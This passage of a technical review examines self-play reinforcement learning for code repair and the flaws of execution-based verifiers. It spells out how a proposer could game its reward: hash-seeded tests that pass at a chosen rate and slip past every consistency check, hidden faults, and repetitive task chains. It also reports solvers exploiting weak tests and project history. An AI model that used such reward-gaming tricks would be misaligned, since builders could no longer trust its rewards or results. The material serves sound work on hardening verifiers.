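The proposer earns reward when its task enters either kind of training, so a low solve rate alone does not earn reward. Training on this reward made the bugs easier. The share of bugs repaired in all four attempts rose from 8.7% to 24.0% for the solver and from 39.1% to 60.0% for the teacher.

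After two rounds of self-play, the solver scored 31.7% on SWE-Bench Pro. A version of Self-play SWE-RL that also learned from the teacher's repairs, but did not select tasks by comparing the two models, scored 29.9%. This suggests that the selection itself helps, although scores varied by more than a point between evaluation runs. The comparison has to be updated as the solver changes. When Liang and colleagues selected GRPO tasks by the gap between two frozen models, the score after one round was 28.2%, compared with 30.2% for the standard method.

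The teacher does not have to be better than the solver overall. Qwen3.5-9B solved slightly fewer benchmark problems than the untrained solver, but it solved some that the solver missed. With this teacher, the solver improved from 195 to 208 of the 688 problems that all three models completed.

Screening with four attempts is still noisy. A teacher that solves a task one time in five succeeds at least twice in four attempts only 18% of the time. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the result of a single attempt can change how their system uses a task. They also tried eight attempts, which reduced the share of tasks that the solver always failed from 34.9% to 32.1%. If each of those tasks had a solve rate of 5%, the share would have fallen to about 28%. Many of the unsolved tasks therefore seem much harder than that, and too hard to solve with a few more attempts.

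### How a proposer can set its own solve rate

With eight attempts, a proposer earns the most when each attempt has about a 26% chance of passing. Wei and colleagues point out in an appendix that a proposer that controls the tests can make them pass at that rate whatever the solver does, so it doesn't have to write a task of that difficulty.

The simplest method is a test that ignores the program and passes at random with probability p. In the invoice example, such a test would accept a total of $100 as often as the correct $108. A solver that repairs the discount would earn reward no more often than one that changes nothing. The proposer would earn its highest possible average reward even though the solver would learn nothing useful.

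Running the tests more than once catches this. If a test has a probability p = 0.26 of passing on the original code, and the filter requires it to pass three times in a row, it gets through only 1.8% of the time.

Wei and colleagues then describe a version that survives repeated runs. The test hashes the submitted code and uses the hash to seed a random number generator, so the same code always gets the same result. Different repairs usually produce different numbers, so each new repair has its own 26% chance of passing. The test can also check for the original code's hash and always accept that code.

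Such a test could satisfy the other checks too. The proposer can produce the buggy code and each partly restored version itself, so it can try different seeds until every result meets the filter's requirements. With one test and two changed files, the proposer needs one failure and two passes. A seed gives these results with probability 0.74 × 0.26 × 0.26, or about 5%, so the proposer needs around 20 tries on average.

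| Check | Why the rigged task passes |
|---|---|
| The code runs | The test finishes normally |
| Repeated runs agree | The result depends only on the submitted code |
| The original code passes | The test recognises it |
| The buggy code fails | The proposer chose a seed with this result |
| Restoring each file helps | The proposer chose a seed with this result |
| The solve rate is inside the pass band | The proposer set the rate |

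A frozen teacher would not reliably catch the task either. The teacher's repairs would also pass 26% of the time, so it would sometimes do better than the solver by luck. Under SWE-growth's rules, with four attempts each, this would let the rigged task into training about one time in five.

How easily a proposer could do this depends on which parts of the verifier it writes. A Self-Challenging proposer writes the whole verification function. In Self-play SWE-RL, restoring the listed test files would remove any rigged test in them, but the proposer could put the same rule in the test script or the output parser. A builder can prevent this by supplying the script and parser, as Yang and colleagues did for SWE-smith, though doing so takes some manual work for each repository.

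Absolute Zero's proposer writes neither tests nor marking code, but a similar trick could work in abduction. The proposer could write a program that scrambles a number through many rounds of arithmetic and returns only the remainder after division by four. The program is deterministic, and every output has many valid inputs. A solver that can't follow the arithmetic can submit any number and be right about a quarter of the time. If the solver learns to follow it, the proposer can add more rounds.

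Fixing the tests doesn't entirely remove the problem. Wei and colleagues describe a proposer that puts the random failure into the project's code, then rewrites the whole codebase so obscurely that the solver cannot find the failure. The solver's best response is to leave the code unchanged, since the tests may pass by chance. Inverse mutation testing makes this harder, but the proposer could still pass that check by putting part of the fault in each file.

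A builder could look for rigged tasks by making edits that don't change what the code does, such as adding a comment or renaming a local variable. The original code should still pass after each edit, and the buggy code should still fail. If the test depends on a hash of the code and passes 26% of the time, eight edited copies of the original would all pass only about twice in 100,000 cases. The edits need to vary, because a test could ignore comments when it computes the hash.

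### A proposer can stay with one kind of difficulty

The second strategy in the appendix requires no control over the tests. A proposer can find one feature that makes tasks harder and adjust it until the solve rate is right. In Wei and colleagues' example, long multiplication, the proposer adds digits as the solver improves, and it can do so indefinitely because no solver can multiply numbers of unlimited length. They call such a proposer a tunnel-vision challenger and say that it could also appear in systems like Absolute Zero.

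Joining several tasks together works the same way. If the solver completes each part 80% of the time and must complete all of them, a chain of six parts has a solve rate of 0.8⁶, or 26%. When the solver improves to 90% on each part, a chain of 13 brings the rate back to about 25%. The proposer keeps earning close to its maximum reward while the solver practises the same small skill.

Each task runs, has a correct answer and is difficult for the current solver, so it rightly passes every check. But the tasks are too similar to one another, and a filter that examines one task at a time cannot detect that. According to *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026), proposers settle on a few question templates that satisfy the reward, and standard diversity metrics also fail to detect this because the questions still look different on the surface.

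### Limiting how far the proposer can adapt

Wei and colleagues conclude that self-play of this kind should not run until the proposer has fully exploited the rules. In chess or Go, more play against a strong opponent is expected to produce a stronger player. In bug injection, a proposer that plays its best strategy leaves the solver with nothing to learn. They suggest three precautions:

- The proposer should work from a large and varied body of real material, such as many code repositories.
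- Training should not move the proposer far from the behaviour that its instructions describe. It can still learn to pass the consistency checks and to judge difficulty roughly.
- Self-play should not try to improve a model's natural language without continued exposure to human language, because two copies of a model can drift into a private way of communicating.

These precautions limit the opportunity and the pressure to cheat, but they don't detect a rigged task. Wei and colleagues also don't specify a stopping point, so a builder has to choose one.

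They are also optimistic because a proposer that is unaware of its own setting may never design these strategies, even if it is superintelligent. But they weaken this argument a little by telling the proposer in its prompts that its bugs will become training data for a bug-fixing AI system. They do not mention the solve rate or the reward formula in the prompts.

A proposer also doesn't have to plan the strategy to learn it through reinforcement learning. If it happens to include a flaky test and the task earns a high reward, training makes similar tasks more likely. The test that depends on a hash of the code is too elaborate to appear often by accident, but unreliable tests and repetitive tasks are simple enough to. A proposer's lack of awareness therefore protects better against the elaborate strategies than against the simple ones.

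### Solve-rate feedback added very little

Wei and colleagues tested whether the proposer's reward needs to include the solve rate. In one version of Self-play SWE-RL, the proposer received +1 for a bug that passed the consistency checks and −1 for one that did not. The standard reward, which includes the solve rate, did only slightly better, and they call the advantage largely negligible.

Wei and colleagues' explanation is that the solve rate is a weak and noisy signal, and the arithmetic supports this. In Absolute Zero's version of the reward, a task with a true solve probability of 0.26 earns 0.65 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.24 when the solver makes eight attempts. A task with a probability of 0.5 averages only 0.15 less, so the reward for a single task reflects luck as much as difficulty. The proposer also cannot learn from one number what made the task hard. Wei and colleagues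 add that tasks outside the ideal range waste computing time but do no harm.

In Zhao and colleagues' ablation of Absolute Zero, leaving the proposer untrained also made little difference, lowering the overall score by only 1.4 points. *CompassPlay* repeated the comparison with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Training the proposer on the solve rate gave 56.9% on coding and 47.7% on mathematics, compared with 55.0% and 48.0% when only the solver was trained. The version without proposer training was run only once, so neither difference is reliable.

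In all of these coding experiments, the proposer and solver share one network, so the proposer changes even when it receives no reward of its own. Bailey and colleagues used separate networks in Lean, so they could freeze the proposer. The solver soon mastered the frozen proposer's problems, and the supply of useful ones shrank. Rewarding the proposer only for the solve rate led to better results than freezing it. Feedback about difficulty may therefore matter more when nothing else makes the proposer change.

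The validity filter has a much larger effect than the choice of proposer reward. Without a filter, Pu and colleagues saw training collapse whichever reward the proposer received. When the solver was rewarded for agreeing with itself, basing the proposer's reward on real execution made the collapse faster.

For a system with a shared network, a builder could reasonably start by rewarding the proposer only for passing the checks. This also removes the incentive to manipulate the solve rate, because a rigged bug then gets no more reward than any other bug that passes. The proposer still has an incentive to write whatever passes most easily, so the builder has to watch for trivial bugs.

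### Evidence from real training runs

There is little public evidence that proposers game execution filters in the ways Wei and colleagues describe. Wei and colleagues present these strategies as theory and do not report a run in which a proposer planted a random test or hid a random fault. Huang and colleagues state that rewarding medium difficulty alone frequently leads proposers to write ill-posed or unsolvable tasks, so they give no reward to tasks that fail their validity checks. They do not measure how often rewarding medium difficulty alone produces such tasks.

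The clearest case comes from theorem proving. Bailey and colleagues started with DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model trained to write Lean proofs, and a fixed set of 3,323 target problems. For each unsolved target, the proposer wrote a related problem meant to be easier. In one version, the proposer's reward depended only on the solve rate, s. It received 1 − s for each problem, or zero if the solver never proved the problem or if the problem was among the easiest 30% of the batch.

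After about four million generated outputs, the proposer began to write long statements that joined many alternatives with "or". These eventually made up more than 80% of its problems, compared with less than 10% of the targets. Its average conclusion grew to almost ten times the length of those in the target set. The problems were valid, and the solver could prove many of them. This proposer supplied far more usable problems than the proposer in the full system, where a second model also scored each problem for relevance and clarity.

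The extra problems did not help the solver with the targets. Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to each run and estimated that the version with solve-rate rewards would eventually solve 65.5% of the targets, against 67.1% for the full system. The gap is small, since their estimates varied by about 1.1% when they dropped half the data at random. The change in the problems is much clearer, and it resembles the tunnel-vision strategy. Better proof checking would not have prevented this change, because the Lean compiler checked every proof correctly.

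*CompassPlay* also trained a proposer in Lean, but its proposer found a different shortcut. The reward favored problems whose effect on the solver resembled that of a problem the solver had already proved. The proposer could see that problem, and at one point 96% of its eligible proposals were near-copies of it. With a reward based on the solve rate, the share of near-copies fell below 1%.

The evidence from coding is less direct. Pu and colleagues' unfiltered run produced ambiguous programs, which shows that unpredictable tasks appear without a filter, but not that a proposer learned to get them past a working check. *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (Choi et al., 2026) reports that when the reward is based only on unit tests, the generated bugs can drift towards unrealistic ones.

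Training length may explain part of the difference. Bailey and colleagues ran self-play for longer than earlier work, generating more than six billion tokens in their main experiment. The long statements became dominant only after millions of outputs. The standard run of Self-play SWE-RL lasted 150 steps and about 2.5 billion tokens. A run of that length may end before a proposer learns a similar shortcut.

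## Tests that accept incomplete solutions or reject correct ones

Programmers usually write tests to confirm one particular fix, so even a test that the proposer has not rigged can accept an incomplete fix or reject a correct one that works differently. Self-play SWE-RL and SWE-smith both have this weakness because they mark repairs with the existing tests of real projects.

### What "fails before, passes after" establishes

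The standard check on a repair task requires at least one test to fail on the broken code and pass after the fix. Let T(p) be 1 if every test passes after patch p, and 0 otherwise. The check establishes only that

`T(no patch) = 0 and T(reference patch) = 1`

For reliable marking, T(p) would have to be 1 for every correct patch and 0 for every incorrect one.

Take a function that cuts a list into pieces of length n. The broken version drops any items left over at the end:

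```python
def chunk(items, n):
    return [items[i:i+n] for i in range(0, len(items) - n + 1, n)]
```

The bug report asks for a shorter last piece that holds the leftover items, and for a clear error when n is zero. The project has three tests:

1. `chunk([1, 2, 3, 4, 5], 2)` returns `[[1, 2], [3, 4], [5]]`.
2. `chunk([1, 2, 3, 4], 2)` returns `[[1, 2], [3, 4]]`.
3. `chunk([1, 2], 0)` raises a `ValueError` with the exact message "n must be positive".

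| Version | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken code | Fails | Passes | Fails | No |
| Reference patch | Passes | Passes | Passes | Yes |
| Patch A | Passes | Passes | Passes | No |
| Patch B | Passes | Passes | Fails | Yes |

When items are left over, patch A adds only the last one as an extra piece. This works if exactly one item is left over, which is the only leftover case the tests cover. For `chunk([1, 2, 3, 4, 5], 3)` it returns `[[1, 2, 3], [5]]` and loses the 4. Patch B handles every list correctly, but its error message is "n cannot be zero".

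A fourth test with two leftover items would catch patch A. Test 3 is harder to fix because if it required only a `ValueError`, the broken code would pass. Python already raises one, with an obscure message about `range()`. The simplest fix is to state the exact error message in the bug report.

### Solutions that do nothing

The cheapest extra check runs the tests on a solution that does no work. Crupi, Tufano and Bavota (2026), in *Improving Code Generation via Small Language Model-as-a-judge*, applied it to the 230 Java tasks in CoderEval, a benchmark of functions from open-source projects. They removed tasks in this order:

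| Reason for removal | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The supplied solution fails its own tests | 20 |
| An empty function passes | 9 |
| A function with only a dummy return value passes | 17 |
| Repeated runs of the same code disagree | 3 |
| Tasks left | 181 |

The dummy functions returned a fixed value of the right type, such as 0 for an integer. Of the 210 tasks with a working solution, 26 (12%) had tests that a dummy function passed. Crupi and colleagues checked 544 simpler Java exercises and found none that an empty function could pass, so the rate depends heavily on where the tasks come from.

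Repair tasks need this check too, because a dummy can pass tests that the broken code fails. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a task from the image library Pillow in which inverting a black-and-white image caused a crash. The test called the function and ignored the result, so a patch that returned the image unchanged earned full reward. So a builder should also try a dummy in place of each function that the reference patch changes, which takes only one or two more test runs.

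### Mutated versions of the reference

A dummy solution exposes only the weakest tests, and the tests for `chunk` would reject one. To catch patch A, a builder needs wrong solutions that look more like the right one. The builder can get these by asking a model for mutants, which are altered copies of the reference solution.

*Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (2026) uses four main kinds of mutant. Some hide the symptom, some repair only part of the problem (as Patch A does), some handle only the test's own input, and some substitute a similar but wrong operation.

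The study used these mutants to grade tests that models had written from bug reports. For each task it made 280 mutants and ran them against both the model's test and the project's own test. A test's laxity rate is the share of mutants that it accepts and the project's test rejects. Among tests that failed before the fix and passed after it, those with a laxity rate below the median of 0.202 counted as rigorous and the rest as lax. Tests that rejected the reference counted as misaligned. A repair agent running GPT-5-mini then attempted each task with and without the test:

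| Kind of test | Task–test pairs | Repaired without the test | Repaired with the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigorous | 552 | 67.3% | 75.8% |
| Lax | 552 | 69.5% | 69.5% |
| Misaligned | 474 | 44.5% | 40.9% |

Half of the tests that passed the standard check gave the agent no benefit. The result holds across cutoffs from 0.05 to 0.5, with a gap of 5.6 to 8.5 points between rigorous and lax tests. These tests guided a repair rather than supplying a training reward, so the figures show that lax tests are uninformative but do not measure how much harm they do in training.

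Each mutant requires a few model calls and one test run. Under the 90-second limit in Self-play SWE-RL, testing twelve mutants would take at most 18 minutes of sandbox time. If mutants were a random sample of wrong patches, tests that accept 10% of wrong patches would reject all twelve mutants 28% of the time. Under the same assumption, they would reject all three failure cases in Self-Challenging agents 73% of the time.

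Some mutants are still correct, though. If a mutant of `chunk` changes only the wording of the error message, a builder who requires the tests to reject every mutant will need the exact-message test that wrongly rejects patch B.

*SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthens the tests of SWE-bench Verified. It first adds tests for code that the existing ones never reach, then adds tests that reject plausible but wrong mutants. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), an inspection found that the new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks depended on particular behaviour of the reference patch, so they could reject correct solutions. The researchers revised or removed those tests before the main evaluation.

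### Hardening a test and a fix together

An agent that repairs a real bug has no reference solution to mutate. It can write its own test along with the fix, but *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* shows that passing such a test is weak evidence that the fix is correct. On 433 tasks, an agent that wrote both produced 166 wrong fixes. In 80 of these cases, the agent's test passed the standard check against the real fix but also accepted the agent's wrong fix. In the other 86, the test was wrong too, which is 1.87 times as many cases as would be expected if errors in fixes and tests were independent.

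The study's method, CoHarden, works in rounds:

1. The agent writes a test from the bug report before it changes any code.
2. It writes a fix and revises the test, which must fail without the fix and pass with it.
3. A model makes up to twelve mutants of the fix, and the program runs each one against the new test and the previous one.
4. If the new test accepts more than 20% of the mutants after the previous test had rejected them, the program restores the original test and tells the agent which mutants got through.
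5. The process stops when the test has changed and stays within the 20% limit, or after five rounds.

Removing parts of the method gave these results:

| Version | Tasks repaired | Tests that pass the standard check |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 69.4% | 78.9% |
| No test before the fix | 62.4% | 70.2% |
| No hardening rounds | 61.0% | 82.6% |
| Neither | 61.4% | 72.7% |

Without the hardening rounds, more tests passed the standard check but the agent repaired fewer bugs. Selecting tests by that check alone would therefore have favoured the worse version. The full method cost $0.84 per task, and the version with neither part cost $0.56. Five rounds of ordinary self-revision reached only 63.8%, so extra effort alone does not explain the gain.

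The stopping rule compares each test only with its predecessor, so it does not penalize a new test for accepting a mutant that the previous test also accepted. A filter for injected bugs can more easily avoid this problem, because it can mutate the project's original code and use that code as the reference.

### Correct solutions that the tests reject

Mutants reveal tests that are too weak. To find tests that are too strict, a builder needs several correct solutions that work in different ways, which are harder to get than mutants. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) points out that when a patch fails a test, either the patch or the test may be wrong. Somebody has to compare the patch with the written request to find out which.

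Liu and colleagues looked for both faults in three public training sets, starting with 17,861 repair tasks that had passed the standard check. For each task, a model with access to the reference patch wrote plausible but wrong patches, as well as correct patches that differed from the reference. The model then ran both kinds through the program that gives rewards in training.

| | R2E-Gym | SWE-rebench V2 | Scale-SWE | All |
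|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks examined | 3,515 | 5,308 | 9,038 | 17,861 |
| Tests accept a wrong patch | 28.1% | 21.8% | 35.5% | 30.0% |
| Tests reject a correct patch | 8.0% | 23.1% | 18.1% | 17.6% |

In one task with over-strict tests, a program's help text omitted an option. The test required a particular function to return the help text, so a patch that correctly printed the missing option received no reward. The rewards in this study come from execution, but a model labeled patches as correct or incorrect. The share of weak tests is probably an underestimate, since the model may have missed some wrong patches that would pass.

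When tests required reasonable behaviour that the bug report left out, the model added the requirement to the report, which saved 1,233 tasks. It did not do this when tests required a particular implementation, because the task would then have been to copy the reference.

Tests that models write have the same two faults. In *SWEPatchTest*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to write tests for 619 tasks and ran them on 82,579 patches. They used the official tests to label each patch as correct or incorrect, after removing tasks whose official tests looked weak or over-strict. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests passed the standard check on 59.3% of tasks. They rejected 88.6% of incorrect patches but accepted only 50.2% of correct ones. They marked every patch correctly on only 9.2% of tasks, and no other agent did better on this measure. The study left out tasks that most agents found easy,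 so these figures describe fairly hard cases, but they still suggest that a proposer that writes its own tests will often reject good repairs.

### How often repository tests are wrong

The measured rate of weak tests depends on how hard someone looks for wrong patches that pass. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked models to write patches that would pass the tests for 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks without solving the problems. Claude Sonnet 4 found a passing patch that behaved differently from the reference patch on 22.4% of the tasks, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so on 57.8%.

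Some of these differences are harmless. Only 8.2% of tasks for the older model and 21.8% for the newer one had a patch that differed from the reference on a case the bug report describes. Such an audit must compare patches with the reference. When Rajan withheld the reference from Claude Sonnet 5.5, 31% of its passing "wrong" patches were in fact the reference fix.

An attacker's success rate shows what a solver could exploit, not what solvers usually do. Rajan provides evidence of usual behavior by examining the SWE-smith repairs that Yang and colleagues had used as training data because they passed the tests. Most of the bugs are injected, so this is the closest evidence to bug-injection self-play. Of 873 repairs that were not identical to the reference, 60.7% behaved differently from it on some input, and 19.4% did so on a case that the bug report describes. A model reviewer judged 6.9%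 to be wrong, including some that handled only the cases that the tests checked. The share judged wrong for R2E-Gym was 5.4%. No person labelled any of these repairs, and a second reviewer judged more of the SWE-smith repairs to be wrong.

*SWE-ABS* gives a higher figure for benchmark submissions. After the revisions, its stronger tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that the original tests had accepted, or 20%.

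Tests that accept incomplete solutions often check little beyond the reported symptom. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes a curve-fitting task in which either of two inputs may have missing values, but the test covers only the case where both do. In a Django example from *Probe to Generate* (2026), the test checks the output of the repaired function but not a second function that depends on it. A repair can also break something that no test covers. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) reports that, of the patches it classified as certainly incorrect, 36.4% were wrong because they made faulty extra changes.

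Aggarwal and Hu used two models as judges to find over-strict tests, and counted a task only when both models flagged it. Both flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified and 35% of the public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. One flagged Django task is based on a bug report about a date field that crashes on huge numbers. Its test requires the exact string "0-0-0", which does not appear in the report. On tasks with known labels, the judges caught 89% of the over-strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones.

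Aggarwal and Hu then had a model loosen the flagged tests in SWE-bench Verified and reran 2,186 failed patches, of which 61% now passed. More patches pass looser tests even when the original tests were sound, so they also made the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the failed patches passed those. The difference is good evidence that many flagged tests are too strict, but 61% is an upper limit on the share of the 2,186 patches that are correct.

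Repairing tests is laborious, and models often get it wrong. Rajan found that 61.9% of the tests a model wrote to block wrong patches also failed on the reference solution. Running each new test once on the reference solution catches these errors. Rajan also cites a human effort that took 404 engineer-hours to repair or retire 480 of 731 SWE-Bench Pro tasks. Afterward, on 23 of 100 sampled tasks, a model still found a patch that passed the tests without solving the problem.

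### What solvers learn from weak tests

Liu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that stronger tests improve training. They took 4,889 tasks whose tests accepted a wrong patch and had a model strengthen the tests. They trained one copy of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with the original tests and another with the stronger ones. The copy trained with the stronger tests scored 59.1% on SWE-bench Verified after 200 training steps, while the other never scored above 55.5% in 350 steps. Repeated runs of the same training method differ by up to about 2 points, so the gap is probably real.

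On the training tasks, the model with weak tests appeared to do better. By step 250, it solved 40.9% of the tasks on all eight attempts, compared with 29.0% for the model with stronger tests. Some of this success was probably false, but Liu and colleagues did not identify which shortcuts the model had learned.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* found almost no effect on short Python exercises. Its experiment trained models on 250 tasks with either the original tests (about three per task) or a generated set (about 105 per task), and Rajan reports a difference of only 0.20 points on held-out problems. The choice of tasks may explain the disagreement with Liu and colleagues, who used only tasks for which a model had already found a wrong patch that passed. Repository tasks also leave more room for partial repairs than short functions do.

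A solver can quickly learn to use an unintended shortcut that reliably earns reward. In another run by Liu and colleagues, a 9-billion-parameter model could look up later versions of the code in the project's history. The share of attempts in which it did so rose from about 5% at step 10 to 99% by step 200. Self-play SWE-RL removes this history, but weak tests can still allow other shortcuts.

### When the solver can read the tests

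Most repair benchmarks hide their tests from the solver, but in Self-play SWE-RL the tests are the solver's only description of the task. A solver that has read test 3 for `chunk` can copy the required message, so over-strict tests are less harmful. But it can also see that no test leaves two items over and stop at patch A, which makes weak tests more harmful. Restoring the test files afterward does not help, because patch A does not change them.

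Scale-SWE has a similar trade-off. Its bug reports rarely omit what the tests require, because a model wrote them from the tests. But Scale-SWE also has the highest share of weak tests in the study by Liu and colleagues.

Wei and colleagues measured their reported gains on benchmarks with hidden tests. A solver that had mainly learned to satisfy visible tests would probably not have improved this much. These gains are reassuring about training as a whole, but they do not show how many of the rewarded repairs were complete.

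A builder could hide some of the tests, as Absolute Zero does with half of the examples in an induction task. If the builder hides test 3, however, the solver cannot know that n = 0 needs a special message. It is safer to show one test of each required behaviour and hide others that use different inputs, such as five items with n = 3.

Keeping tests hidden also takes maintenance. During the training of *Avalon-M1* (2026), a system of cooperating agents, its developers made 305 fixes across 114 repositories of training environments. One public dataset had revealed the names of hidden tests in its feedback.

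For an injected bug, the builder can create hidden tests with little effort by running the original code on new inputs and storing the outputs. However, the original code may do things that the task doesn't require. In Rajan's SWE-smith sample, far more repairs differed from the reference on some input than were wrong, so hidden tests on arbitrary inputs would reject many correct repairs. The new inputs should therefore exercise only behaviour that the visible tests describe.

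## Answer keys that repeat the proposer's own mistakes

Mutants and hidden tests help only if the reference solution behind them is correct. In bug injection it usually is, because people wrote the original project. But when a proposer writes both the task and its reference solution, the solution may not do what the task specifies. Running the code won't reveal this, because execution shows only what the program does.

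### One misreading in the code and the tests

Suppose a proposer writes the specification "return how many numbers in the list are at most n" but takes "at most" to mean "less than". Its reference solution is:

```python
def count_at_most(xs, n):
    return sum(x < n for x in xs)
```

For the list [3, 7, 5, 7, 9] and n = 7, the reference solution returns 2. The right answer is 4, because both 7s count. The solution runs without error and returns 2 every time, so it passes the determinism check. If the proposer writes a test under the same misreading, the test also expects 2, and the solution passes.

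Failure cases may not help either. The test correctly rejects a program that counts the numbers above n. But if the proposer also supplied a correct program, one with `x <= n`, as a failure case, the test would reject that too, and the filter would count the rejection as evidence that the verifier works.

Absolute Zero's output-prediction tasks have no separate specification to misread, but Self-Challenging tasks do.

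A proposer's mistake that is repeated in the answer key always pushes the answer in the same direction, so it can harm training more than a larger number of balanced errors. In their arithmetic experiments, Egashira and colleagues found that training could collapse when a verifier's errors lay unevenly around the right answer. A verifier with symmetric errors only made training level off, even though its error rate was higher.

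### An experiment with known false beliefs

*When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* (Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju, 2026) tested which mistakes self-play can correct. It used Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, as both proposer and solver. In half the experiment, the solver saw a short program and predicted what it would print. In the other half, the solver saw a one-sentence specification and a function call, but not the proposer's program.

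The researchers tracked four false beliefs, meaning wrong rules that the model's answers tended to follow:

| False belief | Correct rule | Origin | Answers that followed the belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| `round()` rounds halves away from zero | Python rounds halves to the nearest even number | Natural | 61% |
| `//` and `%` round the quotient towards zero | Python rounds the quotient down | Natural | 41% |
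| "At most n" means less than n | n itself counts | Planted | 92% or 75% |
| "The k-th smallest" counts from zero | It counts from one | Planted | 100% or 99% |

They planted a belief by fine-tuning the model on answers that stated the misreading and on programs that contained it. The higher figure in each pair comes from fine-tuning on more examples. Before this fine-tuning, the model misread "at most" 12% of the time and "k-th smallest" 5% of the time.

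In each round, the proposer received 3,000 requests for tasks, and the solver attempted every valid task eight times. Training used at most two matching solutions from each task that the solver got right between one and seven times. Most runs lasted three rounds.

For the specification tasks, Chauhan and colleagues compared answer keys taken from the output of the proposer's own program with keys taken from the output of a program that the original model, before planting, had written from the same specification. A control version trained on neither planted topic.

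Chauhan and colleagues measured the results on questions that never appeared in training. For "at most", 100 diagnostic questions had a list that contained the limit, so the old belief that "at most" means "less than" gave a wrong answer. Another 50 questions had a list without the limit. They call these questions neighbours because they are close to the mistake, but the old belief still gives the right answer. For example, with the list [3, 7, 5, 7, 9] and n = 8, "less than" and "at most" both give 4.

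### Three gates between a belief and its correction

For training to correct a belief directly, some task has to pass three gates:

1. The proposer writes a task on which the belief gives a wrong answer.
2. The answer key contradicts the belief, and gives the true answer.
3. The solver sometimes gives the key's answer, so the task falls inside the pass band.

A task that tests "at most 7" fails at the generation gate if its list contains no 7. If the list contains a 7 but the key is 2 when the right answer is 4, the task fails at the key gate, and training rewards the mistake. If the key is correct but the solver answers 2 on all eight attempts, the task fails at the passage gate and is not used in training.

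A falling error rate doesn't by itself show that the answer key was responsible. In one control run, the model never trained on a relevant rounding task, yet its mistaken rounding belief fell from 61% to 37%, although it barely changed in a repeat run.

### The proposer's own key never corrected it

In the first round of one run, Chauhan and colleagues could check 431 tasks about "at most". The proposer's program gave the "less than" answer on all 431, and every list contained the limit. The table shows how often the solver gave the true answer on diagnostic questions, before self-play and after three rounds:

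| Run | Before | Proposer's key | No relevant tasks | Original model's key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong planting, run 1 | 3% | 0% | 2% | 58% |
| Strong planting, run 2 | 3% | 1% | 2% | 28% |
| Weak planting, run 1 | 5% | 2% | 4% | 23% |
| Weak planting, run 2 | 5% | 3% | 4% | 29% |

Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge that their design almost guaranteed the proposer's key would fail, because planting the mistake taught the proposer to write it into its programs. The success of the other key, which moved the solver towards the truth in all four runs, is more informative. Three more rounds took the first run to 88%.

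This is an upper bound on what a second key writer can achieve, since the researchers chose a model they knew didn't have the planted mistake. A builder usually doesn't know which mistakes the proposer makes, so they can't choose a second model that is free of them.

The control runs also show why a builder should measure correct answers directly. With weak planting, the share of "less than" answers fell from 75% to 61% in one control run and to 71% in the other. But the solver replaced them with other wrong answers, so it had learned nothing about "at most".

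### A correct key that almost no attempt matched

Using the original model's key helped far less with "k-th smallest". In the first round of a strongly planted run, the key was correct on 395 of 428 checkable tasks. On the other 33, the original model made the zero-based mistake on its own. But only one task about "k-th smallest" entered training in that round, and after six rounds the solver still gave the zero-based answer 96% of the time.

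The passage gate caused this. If the solver gave the right answer once in a thousand attempts, only about three of the 395 correctly keyed tasks would be solved at least once in eight attempts and reach training.

Training can gradually correct a mistaken belief that is slightly weaker. In the most successful "at most" run, nine relevant tasks entered training in the first round, then 38, 76 and 114 in the next three. Each small improvement made more tasks usable. But the early counts didn't predict how quickly a run would improve. The other three runs began with 17 to 31 such tasks and improved less.

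Chauhan and colleagues suggest more attempts, hints or a demonstration from another model to start the process, but they didn't test these. A teacher's demonstrations, as in SWE-growth, would help only if the teacher didn't make the same mistake.

### New mistakes after the correction

As the solver learned to count the limit itself, it also began to count numbers above the limit. One solution included the line "the prices at most 16 are 4, 5, 9, 6, 13, 9, and 17". In the most successful run, the share of neighbour answers that were too high rose from 7% to 38% after three rounds and 46% after six.

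After three rounds, the solver overcounted on 78% of attempts when the next number was exactly one above the limit, and on 26% to 31% when the gap was larger. It never overcounted on the 12 neighbour questions whose lists had no number above the limit, so it hadn't simply learned to add one to its old answer.

One possible cause is that the training tasks almost never distinguished the correct rule from a similar wrong one. The correct rule is "count the numbers that are at most n", and the wrong rule is "count everything up to the nearest number in the list that is at or above n". They give the same answer whenever n is in the list. With the list [3, 7, 5, 7, 9] and n = 7, both give 4. With n = 8, the correct answer is still 4, but the wrong rule also counts the 9 and gives 5. Across all the runs with the original model's key, only 4 of 10,924 "at most" tasks had a list that didn't contain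 n.

Selecting solutions by their final answer may also have contributed. Chauhan and colleagues examined 840 solutions used in training and found that 95 of them listed a number above the limit and still reached the right total. Training therefore rewarded some faulty reasoning. The planting examples are another possible cause, because their lists always contained the limit. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

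A builder who tested only diagnostic questions would have missed the damage. The first run reached 88% on these questions after six rounds, but correct answers on the 50 neighbours fell from 37 to 23, counting only the model's single most likely answer to each.

### Asking the proposer for the missing cases

Chauhan and colleagues tried to fill the gap by asking the proposer for lists that did not contain the limit, but it wrote none in 2,061 checkable tasks. The original model wrote such lists in 27% of its tasks, which suggests that planting caused the proposer to stop writing them.

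Both models often changed the specification when they should have changed the list. Sometimes they added a statement that n does not appear in the list, then gave a list that contained n, so the specification no longer determined the answer. Other times they added a clause such as "the cap value itself does not count", which makes "less than" the right reading, so a correct key agrees with the planted belief. A better key writer can't fix this, because the proposer has changed the question.

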